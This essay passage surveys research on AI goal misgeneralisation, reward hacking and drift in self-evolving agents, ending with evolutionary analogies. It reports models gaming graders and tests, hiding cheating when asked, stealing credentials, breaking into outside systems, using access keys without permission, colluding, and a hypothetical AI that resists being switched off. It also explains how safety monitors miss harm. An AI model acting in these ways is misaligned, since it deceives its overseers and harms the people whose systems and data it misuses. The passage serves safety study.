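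Males with two copies are sterile, and many versions of the block kill embryos with two copies before birth. Females pass it on at the normal rate of 50%. If two carriers of the same lethal version mate, and the male transmits it 90% of the time, 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of their embryos have two copies and die.

The block can still spread. Let m be the rate at which carrier males transmit it, and assume that mice mate at random, that all embryos with two copies die and that the block does no other harm. The share of adults that carry it then settles at

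h = 1 − √((1 − m) / m)

If m is 0.5, the normal rate, h is 0 and the block disappears. If m is 0.9, h is 0.67, so two-thirds of adults carry the block and a fifth of all embryos die. The block is usually much rarer than this in the wild, and biologists have proposed several explanations. But it has persisted for a very long time even though it harms its carriers.

The t-haplotype spreads, without planning or searching, because the competition between sperm inside one male rewards something different from the competition between mice. Eurisko's H59 gained its high Worth in a similar way, by taking credit within the system while contributing nothing. Ordinary neural-network training gives parts less opportunity to do this, because it adjusts all the weights using the whole network's score and the parts don't compete to be copied. The parallel is closer for AI systems that keep and copy separate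 rules, prompts or agents according to their individual scores.

### The coin at the end of the level

Very simple systems can also learn the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that keep their skills in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and none for anything else.

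Researchers trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. Then they moved the coin. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran skilfully to the end of the level, but they usually ignored the coin on the way. The designers wanted the agents to get the coin and had rewarded them for doing so, so only inner alignment failed.

One part of the agent chose its moves, and another, the "critic", estimated how much reward lay ahead. In further tests, the critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them in 950 images. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall, it ran through and kept going right in all 114 cases, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. The two parts had apparently learned different proxies, "move right"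 and "reach the wall", and neither had learned to value the coin.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels largely fixed the problem, and agents went for the coin far more often. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere in the level. The 100,000 original levels had also varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the end. Designers may not know which feature to vary if they haven't thought of the proxy.

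Langosco and colleagues found other proxies in maze games. One agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in its training had shown whether colour or shape mattered, so choosing the gem was a mistake only if the designers had wanted it to reach a line.

Another maze game comes closest to showing a subgoal turn into a goal. The agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In the test the ratio was reversed, so half the keys were useless. The agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the on-screen icons that showed the keys it was carrying.

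Langosco and colleagues say that these experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimisation. An agent can run right and jump over obstacles without any internal search. The experiments show that a wrong goal can arise without such a search, if "goal" loosely means a place or thing that the agent's behaviour reliably leads to.

### Can learning to cheat lead to worse behaviour?

Running past a coin does no harm. More seriously, a model trained on flawed tests might learn to pursue high scores in general, by any available means. AI researchers call this kind of cheating "reward hacking".

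Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model the size of the company's large Opus models on 80 of the company's real training environments, which they chose because they knew a model could cheat in them. They thought normal training could plausibly look like this if the company had made no serious effort to prevent cheating.

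After learning to cheat in training, the model did much worse things in simulations. In one, it was told that its internet access was real and that everything outside the exercise was off limits, but it attacked another organisation's systems even after describing them as real. In another, it stole credentials, searched a computer cluster for the answer key and tried to take control of the grader. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on building biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

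Yet the model appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader and offered no reward for misbehaving. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the task at hand. Learning to cheat apparently made it willing to do harm for a high score, rather than hostile to people in general. Qi and colleagues tentatively suggest that cheating in training contributed to several real incidents in 2026 in which AI models broke into outside systems during security tests. The simulations closely resemble those incidents, but the evidence comes from one model that was deliberately trained to go wrong.

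Learning to cheat doesn't always lead to such broad misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined two OpenAI models that had learned to cheat on programming tests. One was GPT-4o, trained on 6,000 examples of cheating. The other, from the o3-mini family, was cheating about 80% of the time by the end of its training. Both scored 0% on the main measure of misalignment. In GPT-4o, however, an internal feature linked to a "toxic persona" was more active than in a version trained on honest solutions. The later study used a larger model and a wider range of training tasks, and its simulations gave the model something to gain by misbehaving. Any of these differences could explain why it found so much more misalignment.

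To limit the damage, Qi and colleagues recommend searching training environments for loopholes, monitoring what models do during training, and "inoculation prompting". In inoculation prompting, trainers tell the model that it is allowed to exploit the loophole. This is meant to teach the model to cheat when it has permission, rather than to break rules whenever that helps it. It doesn't remove the cheating itself, so developers still need the other two measures. One of the researchers expects cheating to become harder to eliminate as models get smarter.

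In preliminary work, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training on documents that discuss whether Claude tends to cheat can make it cheat more or less, even if the documents contain no examples of cheating.

Agents can also pick up cheating from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. After seeing a cheat that had been accepted, 94% of them cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. Vaid then gave agents a new problem and an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those whose earlier record had also been empty. Exposure alone produced this difference, so a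 change in behaviour that carries over to new tasks need not mean that training has given a model a new goal.

### How often current models cheat

The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages each model's rate over 25 scenarios. Some of the December 2026 rates below come from InternetUA's news report on the results, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

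| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and rates for one developer's models range from 8% to 63%. Training capable models therefore doesn't have to produce frequent cheating. But the rates depend on the scenarios, and a model that rarely cheats on ordinary tasks may cheat more often when a task is very hard or impossible.

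Models did cheat in a harder setting. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. The institute counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The institute used another language model to look for cheating in the records, which may have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher.

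### Is reward the goal?

One objection to this account is that a trained network needn't have a goal at all. It may be a large collection of habits, and talk of what it "wants" may only be a convenient way to describe them. Hubinger and colleagues allow for this, which is why they distinguish the mesa-objective from the "behavioural objective", the goal an observer would infer from what a system does. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, though it may be only the trivial one of doing whatever it does.

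Langosco and colleagues proposed a way to tell whether a system is pursuing a goal or only has fixed reactions to what is in front of it. They compare how likely the system's path would be under each explanation. In a small grid world, an artificial path that led efficiently to the wrong square had a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-seeking agent, while a path that mostly wandered at random had a 7% probability. The calculation quickly becomes impractical for anything larger, so nobody can use it to settle the question for a modern language model.

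In unfamiliar conditions, a system that relies on a collection of habits will often just do badly, while one that searches for ways to reach a goal can find new ways, including harmful ones that it never used in training.

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner made a different objection. He accepted that trained agents can have goals and may care about reward to some degree, but denied that reward would usually be their main goal. In his view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the robot's routines for spotting rubbish, picking it up and putting it in the bin. It doesn't strengthen thoughts about the button, because they played no part in the robot's success.

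The robot may later discover that the button controls its training. If it has come to care about clearing up rubbish, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent is in much the same position. Turner also rejected the argument that, because training selects for high reward, it must produce reward-seekers. Training selects just as strongly for everything that reliably accompanies reward, such as reaching the end of the level in CoinRun.

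*When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern, who argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. Some agents choose actions by predicting how much reward each will bring, so reward is their goal by construction. Turner had restricted his claim to algorithms that adjust behaviour directly without planning, and his critics replied that capable agents, including people, do plan.

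Language models raise another problem for Turner's argument. Training could not strengthen the robot's thoughts about reward, because it had none, but a language model learns about rewards and graders from text before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since accepted this point and now thinks models are more likely to pursue reward than he thought in 2022. He still distinguishes pursuing reward from ordinary cheating, because a model that writes the expected answers into its program may only be trying to pass the tests, not to get the reward that follows.

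Researchers have since tested for the pursuit of reward more directly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked a version of a model for a random odd number. A stray piece of data next to the request indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

A single answer like this could have many causes, so they devised an experiment that sets the grader against somebody else. They train two copies of a model on invented documents. The first copy learns that the grader rewards one style of code while OpenAI's leadership prefers another, and the second copy learns the reverse. The measure is

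grader gap = how often the first copy uses the style − how often the second copy does

where "the style" is the one that the first copy's grader rewards. If the first copy uses it 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. If both copies followed the leadership, the gap would be negative. If they had simply picked up a habit from the documents, which mention both styles, it should be close to zero.

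Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other authorities stayed fairly flat. The effect also appeared in a test of honesty, in which a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. Whether the model kept its promise depended on what it thought the grader rewarded, much more so for the late version than for the early one.

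They also checked the method on models with a known history. The open model gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 33 points on one coding style, and a version trained to cheat had a gap of 86. A second model, which had learned cheating less strongly, changed much less.

These results count against Turner's claim as a general rule for language models. They don't show that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seekers, or explain why a model follows its grader. It might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek approval to protect some other goal from being trained away. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* argues that current models mostly value approval for its own sake, but that there is probably no sharp line between the two motives.

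### What behaviour alone can show

Many different goals could lead a system to score well in training, so good scores don't show which of them it has, if it has a goal at all. Testing under new conditions can rule out some of them. Moving the coin ruled out "get the coin", and the permeable wall ruled out "stay at the wall". But each test distinguishes only between goals that somebody has thought to compare, and "move right" is still just the simplest description that fits.

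Testing is harder if the system can recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. A model that seeks a grader's approval will behave well in an alignment test if it believes the grader rewards good behaviour, so testers can't tell it from an aligned model by its score. More training against bad behaviour may not help, since it might only teach the model more about what graders want. Qi and colleagues found their model's misalignment very hard to detect with normal behavioural tests. Anthropic acknowledged in September 2026 that its pre-release checks had not revealed the misalignment behind its models' break-ins.

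Researchers can learn more by also examining the training data and the network itself. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The exercise was easier than a real audit in one respect, because the researchers had planted the objective and so knew when a team had found it.

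## Do today's self-improving AI agents drift from what their builders want?

AI agents now do much of the research at the companies that build them, so an unwanted behavior in one agent could affect later models. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026). It worked with people on more than 90% of the research but did none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

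These figures are based on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which listed more than sixty tasks that make up an AI company's research and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Anthropic's own models rated the work for *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The 26% is a rough figure because when a researcher sets the aim and Claude does the rest, a rater could reasonably say that either of them led.

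METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

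People still make most of the decisions about what to work on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes Claude as matching or beating skilled people at running well-specified experiments, but as much weaker at choosing goals. This division of work limits how far an agent's drift can steer the research, but it also means that AI helps most with work that has a clear score, where a proxy can most easily replace the aim.

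### Agents that rewrite their own code

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Nobody can supply such proofs for an agent built on a language model, so *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces proof with testing. The system keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round it picks some as parents, and each parent rewrites its own code to produce a new agent. The new agent takes a set of coding tests and joins the archive if it still works. Agents with mediocre scores can stay in the archive because a later improvement may build on them.

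Only the code around the agents' language model changed, such as the tools for editing files and the procedure for checking a solution. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gains carried over to other language models. In one run, however, the system satisfied a check without fixing the fault that the check was meant to detect.

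The agents could not change the code that maintained the archive and chose the parents, much as Lenat had prevented Eurisko from modifying part of its own code. The designers propose lifting this restriction in future work.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents differently. An agent's own test score is only a proxy for how good its descendants will be, so the newer system scores each agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Poultry breeders do something similar when they judge a rooster by his daughters. Clade scores are a better proxy for coding ability, but neither system selects for safe behaviour, so the coding scores can't show whether that behaviour has changed.

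### Four ways for an agent to change

In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues looked for such changes in self-evolving agents, which keep updates to their instructions, memory, tools or weights from one task to the next. They distinguished four routes by which an agent can go wrong: training its own model on tasks it has set itself, storing memories of past work and consulting them later, writing or downloading tools and reusing them, and reorganising its workflow, for instance by changing how several copies of a model vote on an answer.

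The clearest result came from a coding agent built on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B. After it accumulated memories of ordinary programming work, with no change to its weights, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Apparently, having so many completed jobs in memory led the agent to treat completing the next one as normal.

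Some of the other failures had less to do with drift. Agents wrote tools with security holes and adopted public tools that contained malicious code, which an agent could do before it had evolved at all. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABENCH*, object more generally that the study compared overall rates before and after the agents evolved, so it could not show whether a given failure came from something the agent had learned or from chance.

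### Losing the habit of using a tool

In *Alignment Tipping Process* (2026), Han, Xiong and colleagues followed agents over several rounds to see whether experience would undo their training. The agents solved mathematics problems, either with a coding tool or by reasoning without it. A correct answer added 1.2 units to an agent's score on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. Using the tool subtracted 0.7 units and reasoning without it subtracted 0.2, a difference of 0.5. The tool therefore raised the expected score on an easy problem only if it increased the chance of a correct answer by more than 0.5 / 1.2, or about 42 percentage points, while on a hard problem the threshold was 10 points.

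The agents worked through easy problems, on which they normally did well without the tool, and then took a test of hard ones. Each prompt included a record of their earlier choices and rewards. Han and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini, the small open model Qwen3-4B, and two versions of Qwen3-4B that they had trained to use the tool. They trained one with DPO, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and the other with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, giving 1 point for a correct answer and half a point for using the tool.

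The table shows the results on hard problems before the first round and after the fifth. The last column is the average reward minus the cost, which can be calculated from the other figures.

| Model | Tool use | Accuracy | Net reward per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% | 1.13 → 0.84 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% | 2.31 → 2.19 |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% | 2.62 → 2.11 |
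| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% | 2.47 → 1.97 |

Han and colleagues call this "self-interested exploration", but every agent ended up with less reward than it started with. Skipping the tool was sensible on the easy problems, but the agents kept skipping it on problems where doing so cost them money. The percentages fit a test of 157 problems, so the untrained Qwen model got about seven fewer answers right, which could be chance. The two trained versions each got about 21 or 22 fewer right, which is less likely to be chance. Extra training had raised their scores at the start, but by the fifth round it no longer helped.

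A second experiment fits the word "self-interested" better. Eight agents, all based on Qwen3-8B, chose simultaneously whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did. Agents that didn't collude kept their capital. Colluding therefore had a positive expected return whenever an agent estimated the chance of success to be above one half.

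When success needed four colluders, 76.8% of the untrained agents colluded at first. DPO training against collusion cut this to 57.1% and GRPO to 35.7%. Over three rounds, in which every agent saw what the others had done and earned, collusion rose again where two or four colluders were enough, but early failures deterred the agents where six or eight were needed. The agents followed the payoffs even when this went against their training. Vaid's agents similarly copied cheats they had seen a reviewer accept.

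### Comparing an agent with its unchanged twin

SEABench, which Das and colleagues released in September 2026, goes further in tracing failures to their causes. Its agents are personal assistants that work for a fictional user, with access to 89 files, including emails, calendars, and medical and financial records. The benchmark has 48 sequences of ten tasks. During the first five tasks, the agent can update itself and gets feedback on whether it has done the job. During the last five, it can no longer update itself and is tested on whether it behaves safely. An otherwise identical agent that never updates itself takes the same tests.

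Each sequence lets the agent change only one part of itself: its controller files (which contain its standing instructions), its way of handling memory, or its tools. The sequences cover four kinds of harm. An agent may reveal private information, carry a rule into a setting where it doesn't belong, state something it doesn't know, or act without the permission it needs. Every safety test has a safe solution, so an agent never has to choose between finishing the task and behaving well.

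Das and colleagues ran the benchmark on Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna, which gave 720 safety tests in all. The agents that had updated themselves completed 47.2% of these tasks, compared with 35.7% for their twins. They also behaved unsafely in 43.9% of the tests, in ways that a judge (another language model) traced to their updates. The twins never did. Changes to tools caused the most trouble:

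| | Unsafe after updating |
|---|---|
| Tools | 55.8% |
| Controller files | 38.8% |
| Memory | 37.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40.8% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 30.0% |

The failures often began with something useful. One agent wrote a tool that redacted sensitive details only when asked, when it should have done so by default. In controller files, a new rule that began with "always" often took priority over the safety instructions at the top. Agents that changed their memory often kept a fact but lost the note of when or where it applied.

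These percentages do not estimate how often self-updating agents misbehave, because Das and colleagues searched for tests that the updated agent failed and the twin passed, which is also why the twins have a perfect record. The researchers first kept only safety tests that the twin passed. An automatic editor then rewrote each test up to five times to find a version that only the updated agent failed.

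Such a search can find tests that the updated agent fails and its twin passes even if updating has no effect. Suppose each agent failed any given test a quarter of the time by chance. The updated agent would then fail while its twin passed in 0.25 × 0.75, or 19%, of paired tests. With six versions of each test to try, the search would find at least one such pair 1 − 0.8125⁶, or 71%, of the time. The judge should have thrown out most of these coincidences, since it also had to find an update that explained the failure, but the judge was Kimi K2.5, which also rewrote the tests and was one of the three models tested.

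A fairer comparison uses every version of every test, including those the search rejected. The updated agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts, or 32%, and the twins failed 833, or 24%. In 514 cases only the updated agent failed, and in 242 only the twin did. These two numbers should be about equal if updating made no difference, so the updates very probably did cause harm. But the effect is much smaller than the headline figures suggest. Even the 32% rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the editor wrote all these tests to find failures.

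### Agents that train other models

An agent can also pass its faults to a model it trains. PostTrainBench, which Ben Rank and colleagues published in 2026, measures how well agents do such training. Each agent gets a small "base" model, which can continue a text but hasn't learned to follow instructions. The agent has ten hours and one powerful graphics chip to raise the model's score on a given benchmark as far as it can.

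In the published results, the best agent's models averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the models' developers had trained to follow instructions, using far more time and computing power. But an agent could already do better than the developers on a single skill. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one of Google's small Gemma models to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, while Google's own version scored 67%. These agents date from early 2026 at the latest, and newer ones presumably do better.

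Some agents raised the score without doing the intended training. They trained the model on the test questions, or downloaded a finished model and submitted it as their own work. Some found access keys for paid AI services and used them without permission to generate training data. This is not drift, because the agents had not changed since the start of the task. Like the manager's staff, they found easier ways to raise a score. But if someone used such an agent to build a successor, the successor's scores would be a poor measure of its ability.

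Training data can carry a fault even when the agent does its job honestly. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a copy of GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number in the right format, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The fresh copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

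The researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. They also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of harmless questions, while students of normal teachers did so less than 1% of the time.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, which helps explain it. Training a teacher to prefer owls shifts its weights slightly, which changes everything it writes, including the numbers it chooses. If the student starts from the same weights, learning to imitate those numbers pushes its weights in the same direction. Cloud and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, one sufficiently small step of such training can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the data are about. A student that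 starts from different weights has to change them differently to imitate the numbers, so it doesn't pick up the trait.

Checking the data for bad content is therefore not enough when a model trains a copy of itself. A company that trains its next model from scratch is better protected against this effect, since the new model starts from different weights.

### Changed goals or habits carried too far?

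In Yudkowsky's habituation example, an AI answered "six-thirteen" at 7:13 because it applied a usually reliable shortcut where it didn't fit. Its goal was still to tell its programmer the right time.

Most of the drift in these studies looks like agents following stored rules or records that suit the task poorly, rather than pursuing new goals. An agent with a new goal should look for ways to achieve it and stop doing things that no longer help. The agents that gave up their coding tool instead kept to a policy that lowered their reward. In SEABench, failures usually came from agents taking a rule or tool that had helped with one job and applying it to another. These agents' weights hadn't changed either, so they should behave as they did before if the stored rule or record is removed.

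The colluding agents are a less clear case. They changed their behaviour to suit the payoffs, as one would expect if their goal had been money all along and training had only discouraged one way of getting it. The student models in *Subliminal Learning* did change internally, because the new disposition was in their weights. But a preference for owls or a tendency to give hostile answers isn't necessarily a goal that a model would plan to achieve.

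The distinction is also less sharp for a language-model agent than for the AI Yudkowsky had in mind, because such an agent gets many of its goals from written instructions. If it adds "always give complete information" to its controller file, it forms a habit but also gives itself a new standing instruction. A subgoal that made sense for one task then has the same status as the user's wishes, which comes close to goal displacement. Yudkowsky thought habits could be catastrophic only in changes to the goal system, so he wanted an AI to check every such change consciously. Many self-evolving agents keep their safety rules and their tips for working faster in the same file, which they edit after routine tasks.

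### Would a more capable agent correct itself?

Yudkowsky expected an AI to guard against its own habits, and to do so better as it became more intelligent. He was right that smaller failures would come first. Researchers found these habits in mathematics exercises and in the affairs of a fictional person before anyone reported a disaster from the same cause. It is much less certain that greater intelligence cures them. GPT 5.6 Luna failed half as often as Kimi K2.5 in SEABench, but the two models differ in too many other ways for this to be strong evidence about intelligence. The agents that lost the habit of using their tool ran on small models, so their failures are weak evidence about very capable ones.

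The best evidence comes from the agents' written reasoning. Das and colleagues had another model annotate 480 of Kimi K2.5's reasoning traces without telling it how each test had ended. The model noted whether the agent dealt with each risk that came up in its reasoning, such as a plan to include a private detail. The updated agents resolved 53.4% of these risks, compared with 72.2% for the twins. They identified an unsupported claim as unsupported in 11.2% of traces, compared with 24.6% for the twins, and overrode a safety limit in 39.2%, compared with 20.8%. The traces come from the searched tests, so they probably exaggerate the difference. Still, the updates that caused the mistakes also left the agents worse at catching them, which is the opposite of what Yudkowsky hoped for.

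This doesn't refute him, since he was describing an AI that understands its own design and cares about the purpose behind its instructions. SEABench also gives its agents little reason to correct themselves, because they learn whether they completed a task but never see their safety scores. An agent can therefore avoid a harmful habit only by foreseeing the harm. Many human employees would also pick up bad habits if their manager praised finished work and never mentioned complaints.

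Memory failures in SEABench often occurred when the agent kept a rule but lost its context, which supports Yudkowsky's advice that an AI should record the reason for each shortcut. A direct test would run the same agents again with a reason and a limit attached to every stored rule. The test would be easy to run and would show whether today's models can use such notes.

### Which safeguards work, and what they cost

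Shao and colleagues tried something close to this by telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not as rules to follow. The agent then produced harmful code for 13.1% of requests, down from 20.6%, and refused 66.9%, up from 54.4%. An extra sentence in the prompt is easy to add, but the agent still refused far fewer requests than the 99.4% it had refused before it had any memories.

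Training agents beforehand takes more resources, and its effects may not last. In the collusion game, training with GRPO more than halved the initial rate of collusion when four agents had to collude to succeed, but the rate then climbed as the agents saw collusion succeed. Training also made the mathematics agents more accurate, but they lost this gain after a few rounds of easy problems.

Das and colleagues monitored their agents' reasoning instead. Two small statistical models flagged suspicious traces, and a large language model then checked whether the risk was still present. On traces set aside for testing, the monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harm from changes to controller files or memory, but only 55% of the harm from tools. An agent's reasoning can be harmless even when it calls a tool that leaks private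 details, so somebody has to inspect the tool's output as well. The method also needs access to the agent's reasoning, so Das and colleagues could not apply it to Grok 4.3, whose developer encrypts the reasoning.

A monitor with a 9.7% false-alarm rate would probably raise mostly false alarms in ordinary use, where one would expect a much smaller share of harmful outputs than the two-fifths in that test. If 1% of 10,000 outputs were harmful, the monitor would catch about 71 of the 100 harmful ones and hold up about 960 of the 9,900 safe ones. Someone would have to review more than thirteen false alarms for every real one.

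Anthropic's screening interrupts its own agents far less often. According to Soni, the company checks every action before an agent carries it out, and in August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions, or over 21,000. We can't tell from this figure how many harmful actions got through, or whether any of the agents had drifted.

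## How much can evolution tell us about the goals of trained AI?

The lapses of today's agents are mostly small, so they are weak evidence about an AI that could outwit its makers. Some researchers look to human evolution instead, because for a long time it was the only known case of a selection process producing general intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a well-known version of the argument from evolution in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He and Nate Soares, who have both worked on AI safety at the institute, returned to evolution in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

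### Two conclusions from the same premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Natural selection shaped our ancestors by a single simple criterion, inclusive fitness.
2. The humans who resulted do not pursue inclusive fitness, even now that they understand it.
3. Their behaviour moved far from it only late and quickly, once their abilities had changed the conditions they lived in.
4. Training an AI resembles natural selection in the ways that matter.

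People draw two conclusions from the example of evolution. The weaker is that a capable AI's goals may differ from what its trainers rewarded. The stronger is that a capable AI will by default act disastrously against its makers' aim, at about the time it becomes powerful enough for this to be fatal.

Yudkowsky draws both conclusions, and the strong one depends heavily on the third premise. In his account, modern humans rose over some 50,000 years. Farming came about 40,000 years in and did not stop behaviour from serving fitness. Contraception arrived much later, in a burst of new technology, and many of the conditions that had kept behaviour in line with fitness failed at once.

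*A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) calls the equivalent moment for an AI a "sharp left turn". Soares imagines a company that successfully trains its AI in games and simulations to follow instructions, answer moral questions correctly and let certain characters switch it off. The AI then becomes able to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, which are far from anything in its training. It keeps its abilities in these new conditions but is no longer willing to be switched off.

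Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason that doesn't depend on evolution for why abilities should carry over better than goals. An AI that wrongly believes a bridge will hold can learn from the mistake when the bridge falls. But if an AI wants red things when its makers wanted doors, it makes no false predictions, so nothing corrects it until somebody scores it in a maze where the doors are blue. Many different goals are compatible with excellent reasoning. The strong conclusion needs this as a fifth premise, because the first four don't establish how far an AI's goals would stray.

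### Does natural selection have a single target?

Biologists can describe what selection does to any inherited trait with an equation that George Price published in 1970:

change in average p = [Cov(w, p) + E(w × Δp)] / average w

Here p is how much of the trait an individual has, and w is its number of offspring. The covariance, Cov(w, p), is positive when individuals with more of the trait have more offspring. Δp is the difference between an individual's p and that of its offspring, and E(w × Δp) averages this difference, giving more weight to individuals with more offspring. This second term is zero if offspring inherit the trait faithfully, but not for the mouse t-haplotype, which males pass on to far more than half of their young.

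Suppose some plants in a valley are bushes and the rest are trees, which shade their neighbours. If f is the share of trees, each bush leaves 10 − 6f offspring and each tree leaves 12 − 6f. When half the plants are trees, a bush leaves 7 offspring, a tree 9 and the average plant 8. With trees scored as 1 and bushes as 0, the covariance between score and number of offspring is 0.5, so the share of trees rises by 0.5 / 8, from 50% to 56.25%. Trees keep spreading because they always leave two more offspring than bushes. But the average number of offspring is 10 − 4f, which falls from 10 when all the plants are bushes to 6 when all are trees.

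Many ecology textbooks assume that selection maximises fitness. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2016), Birch distinguishes several versions of this claim. It could be about a population's average fitness or about how well each individual does, and it could describe either where evolution stops or the direction in which it moves. He finds that theory alone cannot guarantee any of these versions.

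A famous theorem by Ronald Fisher seems to contradict the valley example. It puts the rise in average fitness at

additive genetic variance in fitness / average fitness

which can never be negative. In the half-wooded valley this is 1 / 8, or 0.125. As Birch explains, however, the theorem covers only the part of the change that would happen if the average effect of each gene stayed the same. Here that means trees and bushes would go on leaving 9 and 7 offspring. In fact the extra shade costs every plant 0.375 offspring, so the average falls by 0.25.

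Selection can also stop where most individuals are worse off than they could be. Birch's *Fitness maximization* uses the example of the sickle-cell gene variant, which protects against malaria in a single copy and causes anaemia in two. Suppose people with no copy have 10% fewer surviving children than people with one, and people with two copies have 80% fewer. Selection then keeps the variant at one in nine copies of the gene, and only about a fifth of people have the best combination. A mutation that protects without causing anaemia might eventually appear, but it might not do so before conditions change. Birch therefore recommends showing, trait by trait, that the conditions for maximising fitness were met.

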